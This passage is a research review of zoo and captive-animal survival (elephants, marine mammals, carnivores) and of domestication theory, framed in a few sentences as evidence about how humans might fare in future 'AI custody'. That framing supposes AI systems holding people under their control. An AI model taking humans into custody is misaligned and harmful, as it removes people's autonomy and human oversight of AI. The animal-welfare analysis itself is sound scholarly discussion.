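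No single reference population is correct for every purpose, but researchers must state which threats a comparison includes for it to be fair. Researchers studying people in AI custody in the future would also have to choose a reference population. Custody would look better compared with the lives of all humans, including those living with war and untreated disease, than with the lives of people in a safe and prosperous country.

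### Capture, birth in a zoo and moves between zoos

Researchers can also use the timber camps to study the effects of capture, because later living conditions are nearly the same for all the elephants. Those born in the camps and those caught in the wild live side by side, under the same rules on workload, rest, maternity leave and retirement, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In a 2018 paper in *Nature Communications*, Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues found that the captured elephants had higher death rates and died up to seven years sooner than those born in the camps.

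In the 2008 data, too, a captured elephant's risk of death was about twice as high in the first eight years after capture as it was later. Catching and taming elephants in Myanmar involved harsh methods, so a gentler change of keeper may not carry the same risk. Both groups in the 2018 result were captive, so it can't show whether human protection lengthens animals' lives, though *Nontraditional systems in aging research* cites it as a challenge to that idea. The harm came from being captured or from losing their earlier life.

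In zoos, by contrast, wild-born Asian females outlived zoo-born ones. The imported females had arrived at a median age of only about 3.4 years, so Clubb and colleagues concluded that something in the womb or early infancy was shortening the lives of zoo-born elephants decades later. Neither the mothers' inexperience nor the tendency for zoo births to be more recent explained the difference.

In Myanmar, captured adults survived no better than camp-born adults, even when the researchers left out the first eight years after capture. This counts against the objection that the imported calves were a hardy group because weaker ones would have died during capture or shipping and never entered a zoo's records. If capture had removed most of the weak calves, the captured adults should have survived better than the camp-born ones.

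In camps, elephants born in captivity did better than captured ones, but in zoos they did worse. We therefore cannot assume that people born into AI custody would adjust more easily because they had known nothing else.

Moves between zoos also raised the risk of death among Asian elephants, and the effect lasted about four years. In the longer draft, the risk in the year after a first move was 71% higher than in later years. Female elephants normally stay with their mothers for life, so a move can end an animal's closest relationships. Calves that keepers had separated from their mothers early also tended to die younger, but there were few of them and the result was not statistically significant. Too few African elephants had moved for the team to run the same test on them.

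### The revision

The first large reassessment, Scherer and colleagues' *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* (2022), went further back in time, using European and North American records from 1910 onwards. It found that adult survival had improved significantly in both species. Since 1960 alone, the improvement was significant in African elephants and close to significant in Asian ones. This is only a mild correction to the 2008 study, which had also found improvement in African elephants but had failed to detect it in Asian ones.

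*Temporal improvements in elephant longevity challenge the notion of compromised survival in zoos*, published in July 2026, changed the main conclusion. Sach, Stärk and colleagues used records of more than 3,000 elephants from zoos around the world to compare 1960–1992 with 1992–2024. Life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and up to 44% for males, according to the Zoological Society of London, which led the research (ZSL, 2026). In the later period, zoo elephants survived about as well as the wild elephants of Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya and the timber elephants of Myanmar, and in some cases better.

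Species360, which runs the database that supplied the records, gives the figures in *ZIMS in Research*. Infant survival rose by 6% for African females and 7% for African males, but only 1% for Asian females. Juvenile survival rose by 7% for African females, 8% for African males and 4% for Asian females. Lifespan equality, which rises as fewer animals die young and deaths cluster at older ages, also increased for females of both species.

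Sach and colleagues link the gains to changes in care since the early 1990s, including bigger and more varied enclosures, sand floors that are easier on feet and joints, better veterinary treatment and more attention to how herds form. The link is plausible, but a comparison of two periods cannot show which changes helped or by how much. Elephants live so long that many in the later period spent their early years under the old conditions, so the full effect may take decades to appear.

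*Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, a critique by Lewis published by the charity Born Free, gives life expectancies ranging from 30 years for African males to 40 for Asian females. Most of the gap between that 40 and the 18.9 of 2008 must come from differences in how the two studies measured lifespan and which elephants they included, rather than from a doubling of zoo elephants' lifespans. If female life expectancy rose by at most 21%, then by the same method it was already at least 33 years for Asian females in 1960–1992.

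Birth origin probably explains much of the disagreement. The 2008 medians cover only zoo-born females, which made up less than a fifth of the female elephants in European zoos in 2004. A database of 3,000 elephants going back to 1960 must include many caught in the wild. Lewis cites a 2021 report by the Elephant Welfare Group, requested by the UK government, which found that the median lifespan of captive-born elephants in the UK was still under 20 years because so many died early. Most of the older elephants had come from the wild. As they die, zoo-born elephants will make up more of the zoo population, and only then will the records show whether the gains hold for them.

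### The objections, and who paid for the research

One of Lewis's objections to the 2026 study is that life expectancies of 30 to 40 years are far below the maximum ages that elephants reach in the wild, and in some cases only half as high. This compares an average with a maximum. Human life expectancy everywhere is also well below the age of the oldest person who ever lived.

His objection to the reference populations is stronger. The 2026 study included deaths caused by people in its African comparisons, on the grounds that many wild elephants face such threats. Including those deaths lowered the Amboseli median from 56 to 36 years in the earlier data. Lewis adds that the source for Samburu reports lower survival there than in comparable populations. Clubb and colleagues had earlier cited Samburu in their draft for its low calf mortality and growth of 4.6% a year, so even one park can be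 a strict or a lenient standard depending on the years studied. A different source would also have made the comparison less favourable to zoos for African females. *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach about human ageing, reports a life expectancy at birth of 46.7 years for wild females in East Africa, which is above the 2026 study's entire range for zoos.

Lewis also reports from the 2026 paper that survival to age one was still lower in zoos than in the reference populations for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. Part of the reason is an elephant herpesvirus, which Zein (2026), in *Baby elephant at National Zoo helps lead fight against deadly disease*, describes as the leading cause of death in young Asian elephants. Long labours, stillbirths, and mothers that neglected or killed their calves contributed to the earlier losses. Species Unite's *‘Mortality crisis’*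 reports an analysis by the campaign group In Defense of Animals in which one in four calves born in North American zoos died before the age of five.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. ZSL and Species360 funded the 2026 study, and their staff worked on it with researchers from the University of Southern Denmark and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. ZSL keeps elephants at Whipsnade Zoo, and Species360's members are zoos. Born Free campaigns to end elephant-keeping in the UK.

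The 2008 team was more mixed than either side's account might suggest. Its first author, Ros Clubb, worked for the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity that had funded earlier research by her and Georgia Mason. Two members belonged to the Amboseli Trust for Elephants. But Marcus Rowcliffe worked at ZSL's Institute of Zoology, Mason had been a paid consultant to Disney's Animal Kingdom, and Khyne U. Mar to Woburn Safari Park. Mar later worked on the 2018 capture study. These ties are a reason to closely examine the choices that affect the numbers, such as which deaths to count, but they don't show that any result is wrong.

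The claim that zoos halve elephants' lives is out of date for zoo elephants in general. It came from comparing females born in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with two protected populations. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (2016), a survey across mammals, still relied on the idea that elephants live longer outside zoos. Zoo elephants today survive about as well as several well-studied populations that face some danger from people, though infants, especially Asian ones, remain an exception. It is still doubtful whether African elephants survive as well in zoos as they could in a fully protected park, and whether elephants born in zoos will live as long as those brought in from the wild.

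Captive elephants in 2024 lived longer than those in 1960, though they had the same brains, social needs and slow breeding. Poor survival in captivity can therefore result from poor husbandry as well as from traits that make a species unsuited to captivity. Researchers who compare species to learn which traits predict survival can mistake one cause for the other.

### Feet, weight, company and stereotypic behaviour

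Sach and colleagues accept, in a passage that Lewis quotes, that "longevity alone is not an adequate measure of welfare", because elephants can live for many years in poor physical or psychological health. They want zoos to track both life expectancy and how individual animals are doing.

Some of those measures are much less encouraging than the survival figures. The 2021 report on UK zoos found foot problems in 74% of elephants, about as many as in 2006. A third showed stereotypic behaviour. The average group contained only 2.7 adult females, compared with wild groups of 6 to 60, and half the zoos did not let elephants move freely between indoors and outdoors all year. (Lewis chose these figures to make a case against zoos, but they come from a body that the government had set up.)

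The weight evidence relevant to the survival dispute is older. Clubb and colleagues found that zoo elephants were fatter than those in the reference populations and suspected that the difference began before or soon after birth, but they did not follow individual elephants to see whether the fatter ones died sooner. Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity*, write that people who work in zoos are themselves increasingly concerned about how management affects elephants' well-being.

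Conditions vary widely between zoos, and averages hide this. In the Korean survey, outdoor space ranged from 100 to 4,980 square metres per elephant, so at least one facility fell below the legal minimum of 125. Many of the elephants lived alone or had no indoor resting area, and behaviour linked to stress was common in the eight facilities the group assessed.

By contrast, *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare* (Finch, Sach and colleagues, 2020) reported little stereotypic behaviour, suitable amounts of feeding and normal rest in the Asian herd at Whipsnade. All five authors worked for ZSL, which owns the herd, and they judged it largely against published figures for other zoo elephants. The result shows what one zoo can achieve, but it is weak evidence of how common such conditions are. Lewis makes a related complaint about the 2026 survival study, which did not compare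 individual zoos, so a rise in the average could come mainly from the best ones.

### Elephants returned to the wild

If captivity did lasting damage to elephants' ability to cope, former captives should behave differently from wild elephants even after years of freedom. Roos, Eggeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the adaptive coping mechanisms of rewilded elephants*, which followed 11 African elephants living on three fenced reserves in South Africa. Nine had come from the wild as calves, several during culls that killed other elephants around them, and two were born in captivity. Most had performed in a circus, carried tourists or met visitors. The 11 had spent about 3 to 27 years in captivity and, by the end of the study, had been free for roughly 9 to 14 years.

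The elephants' releases varied from careful to abrupt. Six went through a 6-to-12-month programme that gradually reduced human involvement. Two females spent 48 hours together in a small fenced enclosure before entering the reserve, where they soon joined two bulls that had also come from captivity. One bull, Gobisa, got no preparation. He now spends time with a wild herd, with other bulls and alone. All five females have had calves since their release.

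Between 2019 and 2024 the researchers made 275 ten-minute recordings, 216 of the former captives and 59 of wild elephants on a fourth reserve beside Kruger National Park. They counted four kinds of behaviour: elephants touching themselves with their trunks, vigilance, signs of irritation, and attentive acts such as sniffing the air or standing still to listen. They expected the former captives to show more of each.

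The former captives and the wild elephants did not differ significantly in self-touching, vigilance or irritation. The former captives were less attentive in two of the three age and sex groups. Adult males averaged 3.3 attentive acts per recording, against 5.2 in wild males, and young females averaged 2.2, against 5.8 in wild ones. The former captives may have felt safer, or may never have learned what to listen for in the wild.

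The results for stress hormones were less reassuring. The researchers measured the breakdown products of glucocorticoids in 264 dung samples. The median level was about 70% higher in formerly captive adult females than in wild ones, and nearly 60% higher in young females. Formerly captive males as a group did not differ from wild males. As with other hormone readings, the cause is uncertain and may not be captivity. The wild elephants all lived on a different reserve from the former captives, so differences in food, tourism or the size of the elephant population could have affected the comparison.

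The number of recordings also makes the study look larger than it is. 117 recordings of formerly captive males came from six bulls, and the hormone result for adult females rests on two animals because the researchers had too few samples from the third. The study also can't show how many elephants would die after release, because it looked at elephants that had lived free for years. Runwal (2026) presents the findings as good news in *Elephants can relearn how to live wild after years in captivity*, and they mostly are for these 11 elephants, which fed themselves and found company. The females also bred.

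The elephants did not all adjust in the same way. Three of the bulls, Mana, Sharu and Michael, had survived a cull in Zimbabwe as calves, carried tourists for the same safari business and been released on the same reserve in 2015. Mana and Sharu took to living independently, and their median hormone levels were about half those of wild males. Michael stayed with a female he had bonded with in captivity and never left her herd. He was more vigilant than wild males, and his hormone level was more than three times Mana's or Sharu's.

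## Identifying the species that do well

Unlike elephants, most mammals that researchers have compared clearly live longer in zoos than in the wild. The broadest comparison, *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Morgane Tidière and others, 2016), covers 59 species from eight orders, including tree shrews, rabbits and lions.

The team collected published life tables for the wild animals, which give the share of a population that survives to each age. They left out semi-captive populations such as the timber elephants. They built the same tables for the zoo animals from Species360's records. They defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at one year had died. If 200 lions reach their first birthday and 180 are dead by 17, the group's longevity is 17 years. A few exceptionally old animals hardly affect this figure, whereas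 a single animal can determine the maximum lifespan.

Longevity was higher in zoos for 84% of the species, with similar results for males (85%) and females (83%). All 15 carnivores in the data lived longer in zoos, according to the University of Zurich's statement about the research, *Most Mammals Have a Greater Life Expectancy in Zoos*.

Zoo animals could live longer because fewer die in their prime, because they begin to age later, or because they age more slowly once they begin. The team found some evidence of all three. The lowest yearly risk of adult death was lower in zoos for about 62% of species. The risk began to rise at the same age or later in about 69%, and it rose more slowly in about 73%.

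The longevity figure excludes deaths before age one, so a species that lost half its newborns in zoos could still count among the 84%.

### Why short-lived species gain most

The species that gained most include tree shrews, weasels, white-tailed deer and African wild dogs. They have a fast pace of life, meaning they have short lives and breed quickly.

The team measured this by plotting each species' longevity in zoos against its longevity in the wild, with both on logarithmic scales. On such scales, a slope of 1 would mean that zoos multiply every species' longevity by the same factor. The slope was 0.33 for males and 0.35 for females, and even the top of the uncertainty range was below 0.5. For females, the relationship is roughly:

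longevity in zoos ∝ (longevity in the wild)^0.35

Suppose females of a small deer species reach 5 years in the wild and females of a large antelope species reach 20. The antelope lives four times as long as the deer in the wild, but in zoos it should live only 4^0.35, or about 1.6, times as long. If the deer reaches 15 years in a zoo, the antelope should reach about 24. The deer would then live three times as long in a zoo as in the wild, while the antelope would live only about a fifth longer.

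The team's preferred explanation is that fast-living animals in the wild are mostly killed by things a zoo can protect them from, such as predators, rivals and disease. Slow-living animals already have a low risk of death in the wild, so a zoo has less to protect them from. Some slow-living species even had a higher adult death rate in zoos than in the wild. The team suggests that these animals may start breeding earlier in zoos and face a higher risk of death later in life as a result.

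Random errors in the wild figures could explain part of the pattern, because they make this kind of slope too shallow. Some life tables for wild populations are rough, and the one for female American mink is based on only 30 animals. But the relationship did not depend on whether the wild figures came from following individuals through their lives or from less reliable methods, so error probably doesn't explain all of it.

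A more serious problem is that the zoo records are older for long-lived species. The researchers counted only zoo animals whose dates of birth and death were both known, and including recent births would have biased the results towards animals that died young. They therefore used only generations old enough for nearly all their members to have died, with this cut-off:

latest year of birth = 2013 − ¾ × the species' maximum lifespan

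The records include births up to about 2004 for a species with a maximum lifespan of 12 years, but only up to about 1968 for one that can live 60 years. The study therefore compares fairly recent care of small mammals with much older care of large ones. If zoos had improved for every species at the same rate, short-lived species would seem to gain more from captivity even if pace of life made no difference. The team accepts that this may explain at least part of the result. According to the University of Zurich, it would take another thirty years to measure how changes made in 2016 affect longevity.

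King penguins also fit the pace-of-life pattern poorly. They live long and breed slowly, yet their median survival is about seven years longer in zoos than in the wild. Cristofari and colleagues attribute the lower survival of young wild penguins mainly to predators and hunger at sea. A slow-living species can therefore gain a lot from captivity if keepers can remove many of the dangers it faces in the wild. Pace of life is a rough guide to how large those dangers usually are.

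### How far better husbandry changes the result

Tidière, Colchero and colleagues (2023) found that polar bears and bottlenose dolphins now gain a lot from captivity, although both are large, slow-breeding animals that should gain little on the 2016 pattern. Their study, *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, used the records of 8,864 harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins in zoos and aquariums between 1829 and 2020.

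This time the researchers used a method that can include living animals, so the results cover recent care. They described the risk of death at each age with a formula called the Siler model:

μ(x) = exp(a₀ − a₁x) + c + exp(b₀ + b₁x)

Here μ(x) is the risk of death at age x. The first term is the risk from infancy, which falls as the animal grows. The constant c is a risk that is the same at every age, and the last term is the risk that rises with old age. The researchers fitted the five numbers a₀, a₁, c, b₀ and b₁ to the records to get a full survival curve, then used the curve to calculate life expectancy.

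First-year mortality fell from 22–51% before 1990, depending on species and sex, to 8–26% in 2005–2020. Life expectancy from age one rose in every group, to 1.04–3.40 times its level in the earliest period. In 2005–2020, it was 1.65–3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild for females, and 1.77–3.24 times as long for males.

Before 1990, the seals, sea lions and dolphins lived about as long in zoos as in the wild. Anyone comparing species then would have listed all three among the animals that gained nothing from human care. Only polar bears lived longer in zoos than in the wild both before and after 1990.

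Tidière and colleagues link the gains to better water treatment, diets, veterinary care and enrichment, mostly since the 1990s. Keepers also trained animals to cooperate with medical examinations, so vets could check them regularly with less need for anaesthetic. These changes coincided with the gains, but as with the elephants, nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The comparison with the wild has weaknesses. One of the two wild dolphin populations lived in a Florida lagoon where human activity had damaged the dolphins' health, though the other, in the Gulf of Mexico, gave similar results. The records also leave out SeaWorld's animals and those of some unaccredited zoos, where care may be worse.

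The infant mortality figures are probably too low because the researchers left out animals of unknown sex, which made up 14.4% of the records and had mostly died in their first year. Roller, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The historical development of juvenile mortality and adult longevity in zoo-kept carnivores*, used the same database and reported that 52% of polar bear cubs born in zoos in the most recent decade died within a year. The highest figure for any of the four species in the 2023 study is half that, and the unsexed cubs probably explain much of the difference. About 45% of wild polar bear cubs die in their first year, so a zoo cub may be no more likely than a wild one to survive that year, although if it does, it can expect to live much longer.

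About 33% of cheetah cubs in zoos now die in their first year, compared with more than 75% in the wild.

Roller and colleagues followed 95 carnivore species from 1950 to 2019. Deaths in the first year fell, mainly because fewer cubs died in their first ten days. Among animals that reached the age of one, a growing share reached half their species' maximum lifespan. Infant deaths may have fallen more than the records show, because zoos in earlier decades often did not record newborns until they were about a month old. The records do not separate natural deaths from culling, but the researchers doubt that less culling explains the trend. The researchers all work for zoos or closely with them.

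Survival has also improved for other zoo animals, though by varying amounts. In a 2026 study in *Biological Conservation*, Nielsen, Mastromonaco and Roy used records of 41,244 zoo-born lions, tigers, jaguars, leopards and snow leopards. Those born in the latest decade lived nearly five years longer on average than those born in the early 20th century, a 1.7-fold increase. Zoo-born lions now have a longer life expectancy than wild ones. Four zoos paid for the study, according to Species360, and it began when Toronto Zoo asked for evidence because Canada was considering legal restrictions on keeping some species.

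Giraffes had a reputation for being hard to keep, partly because they eat leaves rather than grass. *Assessing zoo giraffe survivorship* (2024) found that the survival of young giraffes rose steadily over the decades. Adult survival improved mainly among animals born since 2000, around the time zoos were publishing husbandry guidelines for them. Giraffes in zoos now generally survive better than those in the wild. They have fewer young than before, mostly because in 2014 the European breeding programme recommended limiting births. A researcher who looked only at the birth rate might therefore wrongly conclude that giraffes had begun to do badly.

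The common hippo is an exception. Zookeepers regard it as hardy and easy to breed, yet Meireles, Scherer and colleagues found no improvement in adult survival since 1900 (*Historical survivorship and demographic structure of zoo-housed hippopotamuses (Hippopotamidae)*, 2025). Adults in zoos did outlive those in the only wild population with suitable data, studied in Uganda in the 1960s. Common hippos may already live about as long as they can, or zoos may still be missing something important about their care. Adult pygmy hippos have survived better in the last two decades, and the young of both species survive much better than they once did.

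### A species or its keepers

A poor survival record can be the keepers' fault, as it was with the elephants. Roller and colleagues call infant deaths and adult longevity in zoos a "snapshot" of a period rather than a "timeless" trait of the species.

Comparisons between species can still be useful. If every species improved at the same rate, their ranking would stay the same. Among carnivores, adult longevity differed between families but rose at a similar rate in all of them, while infant mortality fell at different rates. A ranking of carnivores by adult survival should therefore change less over time than a ranking by infant deaths, which may partly reflect how much zoos had learned about each family at the time.

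Keepers can also create a problem that looks like a weakness of the species. Pygmy hippos are solitary in the wild, but some zoos kept them in groups, where they often fought and some died. Someone who saw only the fighting might have concluded that pygmy hippos are aggressive and do badly in captivity, when the problem was that they were kept together. Common hippos, by contrast, live in groups of about ten or more, but most of the American zoos in one survey preferred to keep a pair or a few females.

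An ideal test of which traits matter would compare species that the same zoos kept in the same decades, then repeat the comparison with later records. If a trait predicted poor survival in 1980 but not in 2020, it probably identified animals that zoos had not yet learned to look after. A trait that still predicted poor survival after decades of better care would be stronger evidence that captivity itself fails to provide something those animals need.

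### The conditions for domestication

Farm animals and pets seem to be the clearest successes, since they live and breed in enormous numbers under human control, although a species can reproduce well even if its members live miserably. But people have domesticated few species. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild land mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet, of which only 14 were domesticated before the 20th century. If those 14 had something in common before domestication, it might show what suits an animal to life under a keeper.

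The Victorian scientist Francis Galton made an early attempt to work this out in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1863), which collected travellers' accounts of people who kept wild animals as pets. A pair of young moose in Canada followed their owner's canoe along the riverbank and came to be petted when he landed. Women in North and South America nursed bear cubs and monkeys at the breast. Galton reasoned that people must have made such "half unconscious attempts" in thousands of places every year since prehistory. He concluded that every animal had had its chance to become domestic, and that those that could had done so long ago.

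He listed eight conditions. The animals had to be plentiful in the wild, and the people had to be hunters. The species had to be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and live in groups.

Galton used "love of comfort" to mean a preference for a dull, safe life over a free and dangerous one. He estimated that an antelope in South Africa had to run for its life every day or two. He thought most wild animals enjoyed this excitement and would never return to a keeper once they had experienced it, but that a few found it distressing and would come back even to an owner who beat them.

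Diamond's list has six obstacles, any one of which is enough to rule a species out. The two lists overlap as follows:

| Requirement | Galton | Diamond | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | Breeds freely | Willing to breed in captivity | Cheetahs bred poorly until zoos learned how to manage them |
| Temperament | Likes people and loves comfort | Not dangerous, and not inclined to panic in an enclosure | Farmers now keep red deer, although deer panic easily |
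| Social life | Lives in groups | Lives in herds with a ranking that people can take over | Cats and ferrets descend from solitary hunters |
| Upkeep | Hardy | Eats food that is cheap to supply, and grows quickly | Dogs and cats eat meat |
| Circumstances | Plentiful, useful and near people who hunt | None | These are not traits that help an animal cope |

The best evidence for Diamond's view is that people with very different cultures succeeded with the same few species and failed with the rest. Eurasia had 13 of his 14 domesticated species. People in sub-Saharan Africa domesticated none of their 51 candidates, but they readily took up cattle and sheep when these arrived from elsewhere. Modern attempts to domesticate eland, moose, musk oxen and zebras have had little success, even with fences and veterinary science. This suggests that success depended mostly on the animals rather than on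 people's skill.

The conditions are less convincing as explanations of individual cases. It is easy to say that sheep had a suitable temperament now that people have domesticated them. A fair test would score wild species on temperament without knowing which had domestic descendants. Galton had no such scores, and he admitted he had not had time to verify some of his material.

His prediction that no suitable animals remained was only partly right. No new species has come to rival cattle or sheep, but people have since bred mink for fur, rats for laboratories and golden hamsters as pets. Mink are solitary hunters, so they don't meet the condition of group living. That condition matters to a herder who has to keep animals together on open land, but not to a farmer with wire cages, so it shows only whether an animal suits one kind of keeper.

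Several other conditions concern the keeper's costs. Diamond rules out elephants mainly because they grow up so slowly that catching adults is cheaper. This helps explain why elephants stayed undomesticated, but it is weak evidence of how they feel in captivity. Galton tells of a tame seal in Shetland that became a nuisance as it grew. The fisherman who had raised it dropped it in a stormy sea far from home, and it found its way back to his hut within days. By Galton's account, the seal was attached to people and could feed itself. Shetlanders never domesticated seals because they had no use for them.

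The condition most relevant to welfare is breeding freely in captivity, since failure to breed can be a sign of chronic stress. But whether a species breeds depends partly on its keeper. Diamond's example of an animal that will not breed in captivity was the cheetah, because its courtship involves long chases over open ground. Zoos now breed cheetahs, and cubs born in zoos survive better than wild ones.

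Galton thought domestic breeds became established slowly, after many relapses, and not because people had set out to create them. Later research also suggests a gradual process. *The story of animal domestication retold*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a review of large herbivores which found that deliberate breeding and separation from wild herds had mattered less than researchers traditionally thought. Larson (2014) describes several routes into domestication. Some animals, such as the ancestors of dogs, probably came to human settlements for food, and the ones that feared people least would have stayed. Hunters gradually took control of other species they already depended on for meat. If early herds kept interbreeding with their wild relatives, genetic change would have been slow, and the traits the wild animals already had would have mattered more.

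### Three explanations of success

A species that does well under human control may have been suited to it from the start, or breeding over many generations may have changed it to fit. It is also possible that people tried many species and lost or gave up those that failed, leaving researchers with records of the rest. Each explanation implies something different for a species that has never been in captivity, and the same success can often support all three.

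In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin noted that rabbits and ferrets breed freely in hutches despite the unnatural conditions, and concluded that confinement had not harmed their reproductive systems. But by Darwin's time people had kept both for many centuries. Animals that would not breed in hutches left no descendants, so the rabbits he knew came from those that did. Their fertility might be weak evidence of how the first wild rabbits responded to confinement.

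Researchers can directly separate a species' original suitability for captivity from the effects of selection by raising wild and domestic stock in the same conditions. Most zoo species are closer to wild stock than farm animals are, because zoos have bred them for only a few generations. The longer lives of most zoo mammals are therefore better evidence that an unselected species can benefit from human care than the success of cattle is.

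Selection may still have had some effect in zoos, especially on species with a fast pace of life, because their generations are short. If so, short-lived species would gain most from captivity for a reason other than protection from predators. The 2016 survey cannot distinguish these two explanations because all its zoo animals were born in captivity.

The marine mammals provide a limited check on whether selection or a captive upbringing explains their longer lives. Before 1975, between 3% and 48% of the animals, depending on the species, had been born in zoos, compared with 82% to 92% in the latest period. If either explanation were right, zoo-born animals should have survived better than wild-born ones. Tidière and colleagues found no such difference in seals, sea lions or polar bears, so better husbandry is the more likely explanation for those three. Wild-born dolphins did die sooner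 than zoo-born dolphins, and most dolphins kept before 1990 were wild-born, so part of the improvement in dolphins may come from the later decline in the share of wild-born animals.

Dropout is harder to check, because failures leave few records. The 2016 survey included only species with at least 25 zoo-born animals of each sex that had lived to the age of one. The marine mammal study required 100 of each sex in every period, and only four species qualified. A species that zoos gave up on after failing to breed it would not appear in either. Attempts to bring the vaquita, a rare Mexican porpoise, into human care failed, and it could never have reached those numbers.

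These rules are reasonable, since a reliable survival curve needs more than a few animals. They also exclude many species for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as rarity in zoos or the lack of a good study in the wild. But they make captivity look safer than it is for a species chosen at random. The 84% in the 2016 survey is about 50 of 59 species. If zoos had tried and lost another 20 species, and those had counted as failures, the share would fall to 50 of 79, or about 63%. The 20 is hypothetical, and the real number could be much smaller or larger. The survey's 84% figure left out even elephants, the best-known poor performers of the time, because their data did not meet the criteria. The team added them to a graph only for comparison.

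Domesticated animals are an extreme case of dropout. If Galton was right about how many attempts people made at domestication, today's farm animals are the species that remain after people tried nearly all the others. Their success shows that some species can flourish under a keeper, at least in the sense of surviving and breeding, but we can't use it to estimate the odds for the next species.

Of these explanations, only prior suitability could help people in AI custody from the beginning. Humans have not been bred over generations for life under AI systems, and they would not have been picked from a long list of species because they cope well. The most useful comparisons are therefore between species that are still essentially wild, including ones that do badly. Carnivores are a good group to compare, since zoos keep many species and have domesticated none of them. Farmed mink and foxes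 should be considered separately, because breeders have already changed them. Among the rest, living longer in captivity than in the wild is so common that it doesn't show which species cope well, so researchers have to look at infant deaths and pacing instead.

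## Testing ways of life: why roaming carnivores fare badly

According to *Natural behavioural biology as a risk factor in carnivore welfare* (Mason and Clubb, 2007), American mink, brown bears and snow leopards usually adapt well to captivity, while polar bears and clouded leopards are hard to breed, hard to keep from behaving abnormally, or both. Polar bears roam much further than mink, but they are also far larger, live on sea ice and eat seals, so comparing only these two species cannot show which difference matters.

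The comparative method looks across many species for traits that predict trouble in captivity. Researchers who applied it to carnivores first concluded that species with large home ranges, the areas they use over a year, fare worst. A later analysis found that how an animal uses its range matters more than the range's size. The species that fare worst are itinerant, meaning they use a small part of their range at a time and then move on.

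### How the comparative method works

The researcher first reduces each species to one value for each trait. The 28 pacing tigers and 8 pacing cheetahs in one dataset, for example, count as two data points. For pacing, also called route-tracing, the carnivore studies used the median share of observation time that affected animals spent doing it. They left out animals that never pace, because published studies tend to pick animals that pace and so cannot show how common pacing is. For ranging, they used the median home range from field studies.

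Drawing a line through a graph of these values could mislead, because related species are not independent data. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and Mason (2018), in *Phylogenetic comparative methods*, show why with invented figures for eight species of flamingos and swallows. The flamingos fly little and have few problems in captivity, while the swallows fly a lot and have many. The swallows are also small and eat insects, while the flamingos are large and filter their food from water, so size or diet, rather than being unable to fly, could explain the swallows' problems. The eight species therefore supply little more evidence than two would. Within each group, the species that fly most do not fare worst.

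The biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a solution in 1985. Two related species may be alike because they share ancestors, but the differences between them arose after they split, so researchers can use those differences as independent data. Suppose one cat species has a home range of 100 km² and paces for 15% of the time, and a closely related species has a range of 40 km² and paces for 9%. The contrast between them is 60 km² of range and 6 percentage points of pacing. Researchers calculate contrasts for other pairs of species, and then for the pairs' estimated ancestors, until they have one fewer contrast than species. They divide each contrast by the square root of the evolutionary time that separates the pair, since species that split long ago have had more time to diverge. If large ranges lead to pacing, the member of each pair with the larger range should usually pace more.

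Newer studies keep the species themselves as data points and build their ancestry into the regression:

pacing = a + b × home range + e

The slope b is how much pacing rises with home range, and e is how far a species lies above or below the line. An ordinary regression assumes that these departures from the line are unrelated. The newer method allows relatives to depart from it in the same direction:

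correlation between two species' departures = λ × the share of their evolutionary history that they have in common

Two cat species that split recently might share 90% of their history since the first carnivores. A cat and a bear share none, because their lineages separated at the base of the carnivore family tree. The software estimates λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, from the data. If λ is 0.5, the two cats' departures from the regression line have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the pair counts for less than two independent species. If λ is 0, ancestry makes no difference and the result matches an ordinary regression, while a λ of 1 gives the same result as Felsenstein's contrasts.

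The regression also gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the trait had no effect, and R², which is the share of the variation between species that the trait accounts for.

With so few data points, one unusual species can change the slope of the fitted line. Researchers check for this by leaving out each species in turn and fitting the line again. If the slope barely changes, the result does not depend on any one species. If the slope vanishes when the polar bear is left out, the result comes from that species and is not a pattern across carnivores.

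Even a result that passes this check is only a correlation. Roaming species might share some other trait that causes the trouble, or zoos might house them differently. Several of the carnivore tests also include fewer than 20 species, the recommended minimum that Mellor and colleagues cite.

### Home range and the 2003 study

Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, then at the University of Oxford, published the first such test on carnivores in *Nature* in October 2003. *Zoo Carnivores Need More Space* (Francisco, 2003) reports that they had expected the lack of hunting to be the biggest problem for zoo carnivores. They drew on more than 1,200 studies of 35 species (later papers by members of the same group give 33). The field data they gathered included home range, daily travel distance, time spent foraging and reliance on hunting (*Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores*, Scientific American).

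Home range size predicted both pacing and infant deaths, while hunting, foraging time and general activity predicted neither. Polar bears did worst, pacing for about 25% of the day and losing 65% of their infants. Brown bears, which can live in ranges as small as half a square kilometre, paced for 10% of the day and lost almost none. Mellor and colleagues report that Clubb and Mason also collected infant death rates from the wild, to check whether roaming species simply lose more young wherever they live.

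The study became known for the claim that a polar bear's enclosure is a millionth the size of its range. This is about right for the smallest wild ranges, which are around 1,000 km². A millionth of that is 1,000 square metres, and the median enclosure in later data was 700 square metres. Associated Press' *Roving animals don't thrive in zoos, study finds* (2003) applied the same fraction to a typical range of about 31,000 square miles (80,000 km²), which would make the enclosure eight hectares. For a bear with a range that large, the real fraction is closer to a hundred-millionth.

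Mason told the Associated Press that zoos should either build larger, more complex exhibits for roaming animals or replace them, as they died, with species that range less. Six British zoos had helped pay for the research. Michael Hutchins, director of conservation at the American Zoo and Aquarium Association, replied that zoos, particularly in North America, had already begun building larger, more natural habitats, with boundaries to patrol and structures to climb. He also called the study's method "highly simplistic" because it ignored differences in conditions and management between zoos.

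Hutchins was right that zoos differ, but random differences would usually make a pattern across species harder to detect rather than create one. A false pattern could arise if zoos tended to give roaming species worse conditions, and this had to be tested before the 2003 result could be secure.

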